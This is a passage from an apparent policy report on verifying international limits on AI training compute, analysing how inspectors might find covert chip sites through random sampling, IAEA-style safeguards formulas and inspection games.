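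Algorithmic progress also reduces the protection that the verifier gets from the evader's wasted computing power. An evader with 37 sites needs about three times the chips, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, it can make up the difference by waiting a year. At the 50% yearly progress that Rahman assumes under an agreement, it would have to wait about 2.7 years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates of recent progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

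### A threshold for memory

The verifier can try to make splitting more wasteful by limiting the memory of unregistered sites as well as their computing speed. The Scher draft originally measured a cluster only by its computing speed, but sites of equal speed can differ severalfold in chip memory. More memory lets a site hold a larger model, which reduces both the drift between copies and the overtraining. In April 2026 MIRI announced an amended definition, under which a cluster must also register if its chips hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100 chips.

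According to Rahman, the change cuts the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The evader can either overtrain a smaller model or spread one copy of a larger model over several sites. Both options waste work, in different ways. Besides the fivefold increase in sites, Rahman estimates that the cost of a run of 10^25 operations would rise by roughly half. MIRI's announcement said it would nearly double.

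In the model, the extra sites matter much more than the extra money. When an evader's sites are too small to see, nearly all the exposure is n·a, so five times as many sites has the same effect as a floor five times higher. Rahman's run of 10^25 operations would need about 170 sites instead of 34, which raises the chance of a find from 29% to 82% at a floor of 0.01 but leaves it below 2% at 0.0001. The memory rule multiplies the effect of whatever floor exists, so it cannot make up for the lack of one. The factor of five is a simulated result, so the estimate of the rule's effect also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

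The rule does not directly affect the 37 sites of 800 H100e in the example, which are already far over the threshold. But it makes violations easier to prove, because a small site with too much memory would be a violation by itself.

Barnett writes that a memory limit might be sufficient, and suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters if it isn't. With g = 0.3, lowering that maximum from 16 H100e to 4 would force an evader who stays within it to use about seven times as many sites for the same useful work. Smaller sites account for a factor of four, and the rest comes from wasted computing power. Barnett warns that the lower maximum would make tracking harder and more intrusive, since the verifier would also have to register the many lawful owners of clusters that small.

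## Inspecting a sample of possible sites

A verifier can also send inspectors to places that might hold covert chips, but it can usually visit only some of them. Let N be the number of places in the candidate pool, which contains all the innocent and covert sites that look alike to the verifier. Of these, n are covert, and the verifier visits m, chosen at random. (In the model of leaks, m was the number of insiders.) Assume for now that a visit to a covert site always reveals it.

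### The chance of hitting at least one covert site

The first visit misses with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − 1 places remain, and N − n − 1 of them are innocent, so the second visit misses with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Over m visits, the chance of missing every covert site is

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − m + 1)/(N − m + 1).

If two of ten possible sites are covert and inspectors visit three different sites at random, the hypergeometric formula gives the probability that they miss both covert sites as 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%.

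A simpler formula comes close. Each covert site escapes the sample with probability 1 − m/N, and if these escapes were independent, all n sites would escape with probability (1 − m/N)^n, which is 49% in the small example. Let β be the chance of missing all the sites that the verifier is willing to accept. Setting the simpler formula equal to β and solving for m gives

m = N·(1 − β^(1/n)).

The table applies this to a pool of 30,000. Its last column is the average number of visits, (N + 1)/(n + 1), that a verifier makes if it continues until its first find.

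| Covert sites in a pool of 30,000 | Visits for a 50% chance of a find | Visits for a 95% chance | Average visits until the first find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 28,500 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 3,900 | 13,500 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 1,020 | 4,170 | 1,430 |
| 100 | 210 | 890 | 300 |

Random visits rarely find a single covert site but are quite effective when there are a hundred. When the number of covert sites, n, is large, the number of visits, m, needed to find at least one is about 0.69·N/n for a 50% chance and 3·N/n for a 95% chance, where N is the number of possible sites. The number of visits therefore depends on the ratio of possible sites to covert ones.

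In the worked example without wasted computing, the evader did best with twenty sites and had a 33% chance of being detected. If the verifier also visited 1,020 sites chosen at random from a pool of 30,000, that chance would double to about two-thirds.

### A lot from a few items, or a little from many

The simpler formula is standard in nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to confirm that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) uses it to decide how many containers inspectors should measure. In one example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kg is missing. A diverter who empties containers completely has to empty 75, so N is 12,000, n is 75 and β is 0.05. The formula gives a sample of 470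 containers.

Finding one bad container among the 470 counts as detection. This rule keeps the sample as small as possible and matches the assumption that one find defeats the evader.

The diverter could instead take a little from each of many containers, as an evader can put a few chips in each of many buildings. Spreading the theft raises n, which helps the inspector, but makes each shortfall harder to measure. A coarse test, such as tipping a container to check its rough weight against the record, reveals an empty container but not one missing a fifth of its contents. The manual therefore plans for three kinds of theft.

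| Theft of 1,500 kg | Containers affected | What the inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 kg from each | 75 | Coarse test on 470 containers |
| 4 kg from each | 375 | Precise measurement of 96 containers |
| 0.125 kg from each | 12,000 | Compare their own measurements with the plant's records and test the total difference |

If inspectors made only the 96 precise measurements, a diverter who emptied 75 containers would escape 55% of the time. If they made only the 470 coarse tests, a diverter who took slightly less than a fifth from each of about 400 containers would always escape. Measuring all 470 containers precisely would catch both diverters but would take about five times as many precise measurements. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes the IAEA's planning software as a search for the cheapest adequate mix of tests, counting inspectors' time, shipping, laboratory work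 and disruption to the plant as costs.

Larger samples help only up to a point against the third kind of theft. Some measurement errors shift every reading in the same direction and do not average out, so the manual warns that the desired chance of detection may be out of reach.

A coarse test can still use sophisticated instruments. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) discusses two devices that photograph the light given off by spent fuel under water. The IAEA has approved both for confirming that the fuel is there at all. For computing, the nearest equivalent would be a power record or an aerial photograph as the coarse test and an inspector inside the building as the precise one.

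#### Splitting a theft among different kinds of item

A plant holds many kinds of material, and a diverter could take some from each. The manual sets the sample for every kind as if the whole amount, M = 1,500 kg, were missing from it. If a diverter takes M_k from kind k, the inspectors miss that theft with probability β^(M_k/M). The amounts M_k add up to M, so multiplying these probabilities gives β as the chance of missing every theft. In one of the manual's examples, a diverter takes 600 kg from each of two kinds of material and smaller amounts from three others. The inspectors have a 30% chance of missing each of the two large thefts, but only a 4.4% chance of missing all five.

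Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, calls this characteristic valuable because detection then depends only on the total amount falsified, not on how the diverter spreads it. A verifier of computing limits would likewise want detection to depend on total capacity, not on how it is spread across sites.

#### How accurate the formula is

The approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so inspectors who use it measure a few more items than they need. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact formula saves at most three samples in the cases that matter for safeguards. The difference is negligible for pools of thousands of buildings.

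The assumption that all items are alike can matter more. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* points out that the IAEA's plans treat every item of one kind as having the same mass. If some containers hold more than 20 kg and the diverter can pick them, the diverter needs fewer than 75, and the true chance of detection is below 95%. Covert sites have the same problem, since an evader with one large site and a few small ones gives inspectors fewer targets than its total capacity would suggest.

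A bigger difference between the two fields is that safeguards inspectors have a list. The plant declares 12,000 containers, and inspectors know where each one should be. Covert computing sites are undeclared, so the verifier has to draw up its own list, and no number of visits to places on that list will find a site that is missing from it.

### Sampling chips instead of buildings

Yonadav Shavit applied this kind of reasoning to AI agreements in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes that inspectors check a sample of chips for signs of large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten also credit Shavit with the ideas of rerunning declared work to check the declared result and tracking each new chip from the factory.

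Sampling chips has an advantage over sampling buildings. An evader can choose how many buildings to use, but dividing 10,000 missing chips among more buildings doesn't reduce the number missing. Suppose that a register listed the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI has traced to an owner, that 10,000 of them had gone to covert sites, and that inspectors could ask owners to show them any chip on the register. The safeguards formula, with N = 15.7 million and n = 10,000, gives a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip after about 4,700 requests. Splitting the project makes detection easier because it requires more chips. On the earlier assumptions about waste, an evader with 37 sites needs about 29,500 chips, and 1,600 requests would give the same chance.

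Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons. If we assume that owners had scrapped, resold or wrongly recorded 1% of the chips, inspectors making the 4,700 requests would find about 47 missing for those reasons and only about three missing because of the covert project. The register would also have to identify individual chips, whereas Epoch AI's data give only quantities by company. Inspectors also could not sample chips that were never on the register, such as smuggled ones or the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace.

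Later proposals apply sampling to the work that chips do. One of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme relies on rerunning parts of declared workloads on separate, trusted computers. If 5% of an operator's records were false, checking 59 records at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The operator could not improve its odds by spreading the same number of false records around.

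This sampling covers only declared chips. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as a separate task. Inspectors who reach an undeclared site may need more than a visual inspection. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that data centre inspections will probably reveal unauthorised training only if the chips keep logs of their activity. Under the Scher draft, though, the undeclared chips would be a violation by themselves.

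### How fast the pool grows as sites shrink

The pool of 30,000 comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite estimates by Pilz and Heim of the number of data centres worldwide. Between 335 and 1,325 draw more than 10 MW, roughly the power of 10,000 H100e, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, roughly the power of 100 H100e.

An evader who cuts the size of each site from 10,000 H100e to 100 needs 100 times as many sites. The pool of data centres grows only about 23 to 30 times, or at most 90 times using the lowest estimate for large data centres and the highest for small ones, so covert sites become a larger share of the pool. But a room that draws 100 kW can pass for a mid-sized business, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States alone has millions of those. The last row of the next table assumes three million.

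| Covert project | Places that look alike | Covert share | Visits for a 50% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 10,000 H100e | 335 to 1,325 data centres | 0.08% to 0.3% | 170 to 660 |
| 100 sites of 100 H100e | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres | 0.3% to 1% | 70 to 210 |
| 100 sites of 100 H100e | 3 million commercial customers (assumed) | 0.003% | 20,700 |

The evader's best choice reverses between the second and third rows. If the verifier can recognise even small data centres, splitting into 100 sites makes random visits about three times as effective. If small sites look like ordinary businesses, the verifier needs at least thirty times as many visits as it would against the single large site.

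When a verifier makes a fixed number of random visits, each site's exposure is close to the number of visits divided by the pool of possible sites. As sites get smaller, the pool grows and exposure falls in proportion. The counts of data centres give the exposure curve a steepness b of about 0.7. Because b is below 1, splitting into smaller sites would hurt the evader even without a per-site floor. With three million look-alikes for the small sites, b is between 1.7 and 2.0, and splitting helps the evader until the per-site floor prevents further gains.

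Wasted computing helps the verifier because it forces the evader to run more sites. With the exponent of 0.3 taken from Rahman's figures, an evader who needs 10,000 H100e of useful capacity at sites of 100 H100e must run about 720 of them. The verifier then needs only about 30 visits among 30,000 data centres, or 2,900 among three million businesses. Even so, 2,900 visits is more than four times the number needed against one large site.

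Koopmanschap and Barten pass on their source's warning that the count of data centres above 10 MW is probably too low, because it misses those that companies run for themselves and some in China. Counts of small data centres are probably too low as well, perhaps more so, since a server room in an office basement is easier to overlook than a 10 MW hall. At the low estimates, splitting would raise the covert share unless the pool above 0.1 MW were more than three times as large as reported, and a threefold correction is modest for a count of server rooms.

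The argument about dispersal therefore depends mostly on whether the verifier can tell a small computing site from a shop or a clinic with the same electricity bill. A signal that removes only innocent places from the list reduces the number of visits needed in proportion. If it removes 90% of the innocent places but also half of the covert sites, the verifier needs about a fifth as many visits. But if there is only one covert site, it has a 50% chance of being removed from the list.

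### Missed finds and false alarms

Inspectors can accuse someone who has obeyed the rules, known as a false alarm or error of the first kind, or miss someone who has broken them, known as an error of the second kind (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020, *Inspection Games over Time*).

An inspector may miss a covert site during a visit, because the chips are behind a locked door or the inspector sees only part of the building. If a visit to a covert site reveals it with probability d, the chance of missing every site becomes about (1 − d·m/N)^n, and the number of visits needed grows by a factor of 1/d. With d = 0.5, the verifier needs 2,040 visits instead of 1,020 for an even chance of finding at least one of twenty sites in a pool of 30,000. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, makes a similar correction for imprecise instruments in nuclear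 plants, then adds smaller samples measured with better instruments to catch what the first samples miss.

Visiting more places cannot always make up for a low chance d of detecting a site when visiting it. Even if the verifier visits every place in the pool once, it misses all n sites with probability (1 − d)^n. If d = 0.4, that probability is 60% for one site, so the verifier has less than an even chance of finding it. For twenty sites, the probability is 0.004%.

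False alarms matter most when the verifier screens the whole pool remotely and inspects only the places that look suspicious. Suppose a test flags 1% of innocent places and half of the covert ones. In a pool of 30,000 with twenty covert sites, it flags about 300 innocent places and ten covert ones, so 97% of the follow-up visits are needless. Still, those 310 visits are almost certain to find at least one covert site, whereas 1,020 random visits would have only an even chance. In a pool of three million, the same test produces 30,000 needless follow-ups, about as many as there are data centres in the smaller pool.

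A stricter test reduces false alarms but misses more covert sites, a trade-off that works against an evader with many sites. Suppose the verifier follows up only on places that two independent tests of this kind both flag. It then has about three false alarms among 30,000 places, and each covert site has a 25% chance of being flagged by both tests. The chance that the verifier finds at least one covert site is therefore 25% if there is only one and 99.7% if there are twenty.

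That last figure assumes that the test results are independent across sites. If the evader built all twenty sites alike, so that the tests flag either all of them or none, the chance of flagging any stays at 25%.

Needless visits waste the inspectors' time and can also burden the party being inspected. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's monograph, Akira Okada notes that a false alarm often imposes burdens on both sides. When the parties are rival states, a visit to an innocent building also lets foreign inspectors see whatever lawful work goes on there. The verifier can learn from its mistakes, because a cold store that triggers an alarm in January will probably trigger it again in February, and the inspectors will already know why.

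### How many visits would a treaty allow?

A treaty that allows inspections at short notice usually has to set how many are allowed. In early 1963, during talks on a ban on nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts the dispute as a warning for AI agreements. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so only a visit could settle whether an ambiguous tremor was a false alarm. But each inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than results of a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

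Three and seven were bargaining positions that no treaty adopted, but they show what such numbers would mean for a search. The table also includes the roughly 3,000 verification activities that the IAEA carries out each year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The table counts each activity as one visit to a new place.

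| Visits a year in a pool of 30,000 | Chance of a find with 1 covert site | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Random inspection is pointless with a handful of visits, which are useful only for confirming a suspicion the verifier already has. To have an even chance of finding at least one of twenty covert sites, a verifier with seven visits needs a list of at most about 215 places that includes all twenty, and one with three visits needs a list of at most about 100. About one in ten places on the longer list would have to be covert, and about one in five on the shorter.

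An inspectorate with the IAEA's workload could search a pool of data centres at random and expect to find something if the evader had split its project. But the IAEA mostly returns to facilities it already knows, more than twice a year each on average, and visiting 3,000 unfamiliar buildings would be harder. The inspectorate would also have to work quickly. The 10^26-operation run in the running example takes 116 days if splitting it wastes no compute, and Daley argues that a verifier who detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied has information but no warning. To have an even chance of finding one of the twenty sites within 116 days, inspectors would need to make visits at a rate of about 3,200 a year.

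The choice of β is political, like the choice of the number of inspections. Raising the chance of a find from 50% to 95% roughly quadruples the visits needed against twenty sites. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to use any remaining uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive inspection and so makes the agreement harder to accept.

Some treaties avoided sampling by stationing inspectors continuously at one site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This works for declared sites of known importance. It could be used at the largest data centres, or at the factories that make the chips, but inspectors cannot be stationed at a hidden site until somebody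 has found it.

Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a place it suspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, however, that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. They propose that unusual readings from a monitoring network should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

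If alarms triggered inspections automatically, the false-alarm rate would determine how many needless inspections the treaty required. A network that screened 30,000 places once a year and flagged 1% of the innocent ones would trigger about 300 needless inspections, roughly forty times the seven a year that Washington requested in 1963. To stay within seven, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.02%. The network would also need the consent of the monitored state, at least for the visits. Wasil and colleagues accordingly class inspections among the methods that depend on access granted by the suspected country.

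## Dividing the verifier's effort when the evader responds

Random visits work against an evader that chose its sites without considering where inspectors would go, but a real evader will adapt. If the verifier searches only for buildings that draw 10 MW, the evader will use buildings that draw less. If inspectors always come in spring, the evader will train in autumn. The verifier therefore needs a plan that still works after the evader has guessed it. Game theorists have studied this problem for more than sixty years.

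### Dresher's game

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited means checks whether someone obeys rules they have an incentive to break. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits, fare dodging and pollution, and von Stengel points readers to his survey with Rudolf Avenhaus and Shmuel Zamir. In Melvin Dresher's classic version, from 1962, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The other party violates at most once and can count the visits. A visit in the same period as the violation always reveals it, and the game then ends.

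The smallest case has two months, one visit and one possible violation. Suppose a declared data centre might run a prohibited training job in either month. The evader gains 1 if the job goes unnoticed, loses 1 if the verifier catches it, and gets 0 if there is no violation. The verifier's payoffs are the negatives of these. Let v be the chance that the verifier uses its visit in the first month.

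An evader that violates in the first month expects (1 − v) − v, or 1 − 2v. An evader that waits can see whether the inspectors came. If they did, they have no visit left, so the evader can violate safely in the second month and gain 1. If they did not, they will come in the second month, so it obeys. Waiting is therefore worth v. The evader takes the better of the two options, and the verifier does best by making them equal:

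1 − 2v = v, so v = 1/3.

The evader's expected payoff is then 1/3 whichever option it chooses. The evader must also be unpredictable, so it violates in the first month with probability 1/3. The verifier saves its visit for the second month with probability 2/3, because once the evader has seen the visit, it can violate without being caught.

When the penalty equals the gain, von Stengel gives the evader's expected payoff for n months and m visits as C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b months from a. For three visits in twelve months, this is 165/299. The next table includes the three visits a year that Moscow proposed in 1963 and the seven that Washington proposed, applied here to a single known site.

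| Visits in twelve months | Chance of a visit in the first month | Evader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 7 | 45% | 0.10 |
| 12 | 100% | 0 |

Any quota below twelve leaves the evader something to gain, since it can wait for the visits to run out. Von Stengel proves that the same chances of a visit are best even if the evader plans several violations and the verifier never learns whether one has already succeeded. His proof assumes that the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the evader would have gained from it. The result is useful because a verifier will rarely know how many prohibited runs an evader intends.

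### Announcing the plan first

Under Dresher's payoffs, whatever hurts one side helps the other. In 1966 Michael Maschler pointed out that a violation is usually bad for the verifier even when inspectors catch it, because the agreement has failed to prevent it. Suppose the verifier in the two-month game loses 1 from an unnoticed violation and 0.5 from one that it catches. The best v is still 1/3, because it depends only on the evader's payoffs. But the evader now violates in the first month with probability 2/3, and the verifier expects to lose 2/3.

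Maschler then let the verifier announce the chance of a visit in advance and commit to it. If the verifier commits to a 1/3 chance of a visit in the first month, the evader is indifferent between violating at once and waiting. It will presumably wait, because the verifier could otherwise commit to a chance slightly above 1/3, which would make waiting better. So the evader obeys while a visit remains, and violates in the second month only if the inspectors have already come. The verifier's expected loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3 without any extra visits, and the evader's payoff does not change. Von Stengel shows that the result holds for any number of months, visits and intended violations.

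The verifier's commitment has to be believable. A verifier that expects the evader to obey in the first month would rather save its visit, and an evader that foresees this has no reason to obey. Maschler's verifier therefore uses a randomising device with odds that the other side can check. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could replace the fixed quota with an overall frequency of inspection and a public randomising device. With the payoffs above, a fresh draw each month with a 50% chance of a visit reduces the evader's expected gain from violating to zero in every month. That takes six visits a year on average, fewer than the quota of seven that still left the evader an expected gain of 0.10. The drawback is political, because both states would have to accept that inspectors might come twelve times in a year.

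These results assume that a visit always finds a violation and never produces a false accusation. They also assume that the verifier knows where the site is, so the only unknown is when the evader will violate. In the search for covert sites, the verifier must also decide where to look.

### A game over site size

Suppose the evader can hide its 10,000 H100e in either two large sites of 5,000 or twenty small sites of 500. The verifier divides a fixed amount of effort between searching for large sites and searching for small ones, which need different sensors and different lists of places. Assume that exposure is proportional to effort, and that each large site has an exposure of 1 if all the effort goes to large sites, while each small site has an exposure of 0.05 if all of it goes to small sites. If x is the share of effort spent on large sites, the evader's total exposure is 2x with two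 large sites and 20 × 0.05 × (1 − x) = 1 − x with twenty small ones.

| Share of effort on large sites | Chance of a find with two large sites | Chance of a find with twenty small sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% |
| One third | 49% | 49% |
| Half | 63% | 39% |
| All | 86% | 0% |

The evader picks the lower figure in each row. A verifier who puts all its effort into large sites, because its effort works best there, finds nothing. An even split raises detection to 39%, but the evader still does better with small sites. The best plan, called an equalising allocation, sets 2x equal to 1 − x, so x is 1/3 and the chance of a find is 49% whichever size the evader uses. The verifier can publish this plan because the evader cannot use the information, but it must keep the next inspection locations secret.

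The evader's best reply is also a mixture. Moving one percentage point of effort from small sites to large ones raises the exposure of the two large sites by 0.02 and lowers the exposure of the twenty small ones by 0.01. If the evader chose each option equally often, the verifier would gain from the move. That gain disappears only if the evader chooses small sites twice as often as large ones, so it picks large sites with probability 1/3.

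A bigger evader doesn't have to gamble on the verifier's allocation. With 30,000 H100e, it could put 10,000 in two large sites and 20,000 in forty small ones. Its total exposure would then be 2 however the verifier divided its effort, the same per chip as under the equalising allocation.

### The rule for any number of sizes

The general rule is to equalise exposure per unit of capacity across all the site sizes the evader might use. Let w be the exposure that one site of size s would have if the verifier spent all its effort on that size. The best share of effort for each size is proportional to s/w, and the evader's total exposure is C divided by the sum of s/w over all sizes. In the example, s/w is 5,000 for large sites and 10,000 for small ones, which gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3 and a total exposure of 10,000/15,000.

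Most of the effort goes to the site size where searching is least effective. Suppose the evader could also use a hundred sites of 100 H100e, each with an exposure of 0.005 if the verifier searched for nothing else. The shares of effort become 1/7 for the largest size, 2/7 for the middle one and 4/7 for the smallest, and the chance of a find falls from 49% to 25%. Each additional size the evader can use lowers that chance, because the verifier has to divide its effort further. If the verifier could make the smallest size unusable by some other means, the chance would return to 49% without any more search effort.

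The per-site floor is one such means, because it applies to every site and there are many more small sites than large ones. With a floor of 0.01, the twenty small sites have an exposure of 0.2 before any search, and the two large ones have 0.02. The verifier can then raise the share of effort on large sites from 33% to 39%, and the chance of a find rises to 55%. Above a floor of about 0.11, the verifier should stop searching for small sites altogether, because people and paperwork would expose twenty small sites at least as much as the whole search effort exposes two large ones. The rule therefore applies only to the sizes in use, since a size that is already too exposed needs no search effort.

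Wasted computing has a similar effect. If splitting training across n sites multiplies the computing needed by n^0.3, an exponent taken from Rahman's figures, the evader needs about three large sites or 72 small ones for 10,000 H100e of useful capacity. Equalising the chance of a find between these two options puts 55% of the verifier's effort on large sites, and that chance is then about 80%.

These shares depend on w, which nobody has measured for any size. A verifier that overestimates how well it can find small sites will put too little effort into them, which makes them the safer choice for the evader. If the true w for small sites were 0.025 instead of 0.05, a verifier that kept a third of its effort on large sites would have a 28% chance of finding an evader in small sites. With the correct value, it would put a fifth of its effort on large sites and have a 33% chance.

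### Spreading effort or concentrating it at random

The size game assumes that effort is divisible and that half the effort gives half the exposure. The probability of detection is then a concave function of effort, meaning that each additional unit adds less than the one before. If a small effort achieves almost nothing and returns increase at first, the function starts out convex, and the verifier should divide its effort differently.

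Suppose one of ten similar buildings is covert. The verifier has ten inspector-days and picks which buildings to inspect at random. In the first row of the next table, each day spent in the covert building has a 50% chance of revealing it. In the second row, the inspectors need the first day in any building to gain access and orient themselves, and only later days can reveal anything.

| How a visit works | One day in all ten | Two days in five | Five days in two | Ten days in one |
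|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day counts | 50% | 38% | 19% | 10% |
| The first day finds nothing | 0% | 25% | 19% | 10% |

The verifier should choose the visit length that gives the highest chance of detection per day, then make as many visits of that length as its inspection days allow. If every day of a visit can lead to detection, it should spread its days over as many buildings as possible. If the first day of each visit is wasted, one-day visits find nothing, and it does best to spend two or three days at each of a random selection of buildings. The evader solved the same kind of problem when it chose the site size with the lowest exposure per chip.

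The inspectors have to choose buildings at random. If the evader could predict which five they would inspect, it would use one of the others, and the inspectors would find nothing.

The same reasoning applies to dividing effort between large and small sites. If the verifier picked one size at random and put all its effort there, the best odds would be 42% for large sites and 58% for small ones, with a 37% chance of a find, compared with 49% from spreading its effort. If exposure instead grows with the square of effort, half the effort gives a quarter of the exposure. Full effort still gives an exposure of 1 for each large site and 0.05 for each small one, so picking at random still yields 37%, but the best fixed division yields only 29%.

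Which case applies probably depends on the method. Analysts reading electricity records can start with the most suspicious accounts, so returns should diminish from the beginning. A team that has to learn to recognise a new type of building may find nothing for months, so its early failures would be weak evidence about whether it deserves a larger budget.

### Several hidden items in many places

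Recent work extends these games to evaders that hide many items at once. In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan study an inspector who assigns search teams of different quality to locations, while an adversary distributes illegal items of different value among the same locations. Each location can hold a limited number of items and receives at most one team. Each team has a fixed chance of finding each item in the location it searches. The inspector wants to maximise the expected value of the items found, and neither side knows exactly what the other has.

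McCann and Dahan prove that this game has an equilibrium in which the locations fall into zones. Within a zone, all locations have the same chance of detection, because the inspector rotates its teams evenly among them. The inspector sends its best teams to the zones with the largest locations. The adversary puts its most valuable items in the smallest locations, where the search is weakest.

One of their examples has five locations with room for 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 items. The teams find 90%, 80%, 80%, 55% and none of what is in the location they search. The adversary has 16 items worth 108 in total. In equilibrium the three largest locations share the three best teams, so an item there has an 83% chance of discovery, against 55% in the fourth location. The smallest is never searched, although it holds one of the two most valuable items. The inspector expects to find goods worth about 74. The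 example also gives a careless arrangement of the same items, against which the teams would have found goods worth 84.7.

McCann and Dahan conclude that the inspector gains nothing by concealing how good its search teams are, because the adversary's best plan does not depend on it. The equilibrium also stays the same if the inspector commits to its odds first, as in the size game. But the inspector does benefit from information about the adversary. In a case study of drug shipments through American ports, reducing the inspector's uncertainty about shipment volume raised the value of seized drugs by up to $20 million a year in California and $7 million in Florida.

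*Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) models a case closer to a verifier with several kinds of sensor. A defender places a limited number of identical detectors in a network. Each position covers a set of components and has its own probability of detecting an attack on them. The sets can overlap, as a satellite's field of view and a utility's records might cover some of the same buildings. The attacker strikes several components and tries to get as many attacks as possible past the detectors.

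Overlap makes the defender's problem much harder. Bahamondes and Dahan prove that finding the best detector placement is NP-hard even when the attack plan is known, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They partly get around this by describing the attacker only by the probability that it targets each component, and by using approximate methods with proven error bounds. These bounds loosen as the detectors duplicate each other more, and in the worst case no useful guarantee is possible. They tested the methods on gas distribution networks in the United States and Europe. The simple equalising rule above avoids these difficulties by assuming that effort spent on one size finds nothing of another.

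Both models add up what the inspector finds or misses item by item, so they describe a weak agreement, under which the evader loses only the sites that the verifier finds. If finding one site exposes the rest, the choice of which sites to search together also matters, because two plans that find the same number of sites on average can have very different chances of finding at least one.

Neither model gives the evader a reason to limit the number of hiding places. McCann and Dahan's detection rate depends on the search team and does not rise with the number of items in a location, so their model has no term like k·s^b. Using an empty location also carries no penalty, so there is no floor. The principle that locations in use should be equally risky does carry over to covert computing, as does the finding that an inspector loses little by revealing how well it can detect.

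### How the cloud game differs

In June 2025 RAND, an American policy research institute, published a game-theoretic report on detecting training runs in rented cloud capacity, where the evader uses data centres that belong to someone else. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND calculated that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have been concealed as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

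In the size game, the verifier does not know where the chips are. A cloud provider knows where every job runs and who pays for it, but has to work out what the job is for. It can look at all its jobs at once, so it does not need to divide its effort among places, but it has limited staff to follow up alarms.

The evader's choice of size changes too. A smaller site is somewhat harder for satellites to see, but a job just below a reporting threshold is invisible to the rule, so the evader only has to split the work into enough jobs to keep each one under the threshold. Equalising cannot help, because putting more effort into enforcing the threshold does not expose jobs below it. The verifier needs a signal that does not depend on size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes two to the RAND report. One is the share of a job's instructions that are multiply-and-add operations, which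 is unusually high in AI work, and the other is a check on the customer's identity and purpose.

In the notation used for sites, an identity check sets a floor on each account's detection probability. If each of 58 accounts had a 1% chance of attracting suspicion, the provider would have a 44% chance of noticing at least one. If each had a 0.1% chance, that would fall to 6%. An evader that ran all the jobs from one account would face the check only once, but the provider could then add the jobs together, as Seferis and Fist propose.

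The BLOOM figures are for a small run, which would not reach the limit of 10^24 operations in the Scher draft. Its reported power use of about 3,600 kWh a day averages 150 kW, which is ordinary for a mid-sized business, so the provider's electricity meter would be of little help either. A run spread over several companies is a harder problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes that case from a run spread over one provider's own data centres, which the provider can see as a whole. With several providers, each would be in the verifier's position, seeing one small piece and not knowing whether there were others.

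### Better informants or better sensors

A verifier can also spend money on changing the detection curve itself. It can raise the floor a, for example by rewarding informants, or raise k with sensors that see better. The formula for the evader's best division shows which pays more. Least total exposure is proportional to

a^(1 − 1/b) · k^(1/b).

At b = 2 both exponents are 1/2, so doubling either quantity has the same effect. The next table starts from the 33% chance of a find in the worked example and assumes that the evader chooses its best number of sites again after the improvement.

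| Assumed b | Chance of a find after doubling the floor | Chance of a find after doubling k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 47% |
| 2 | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 47% | 40% |

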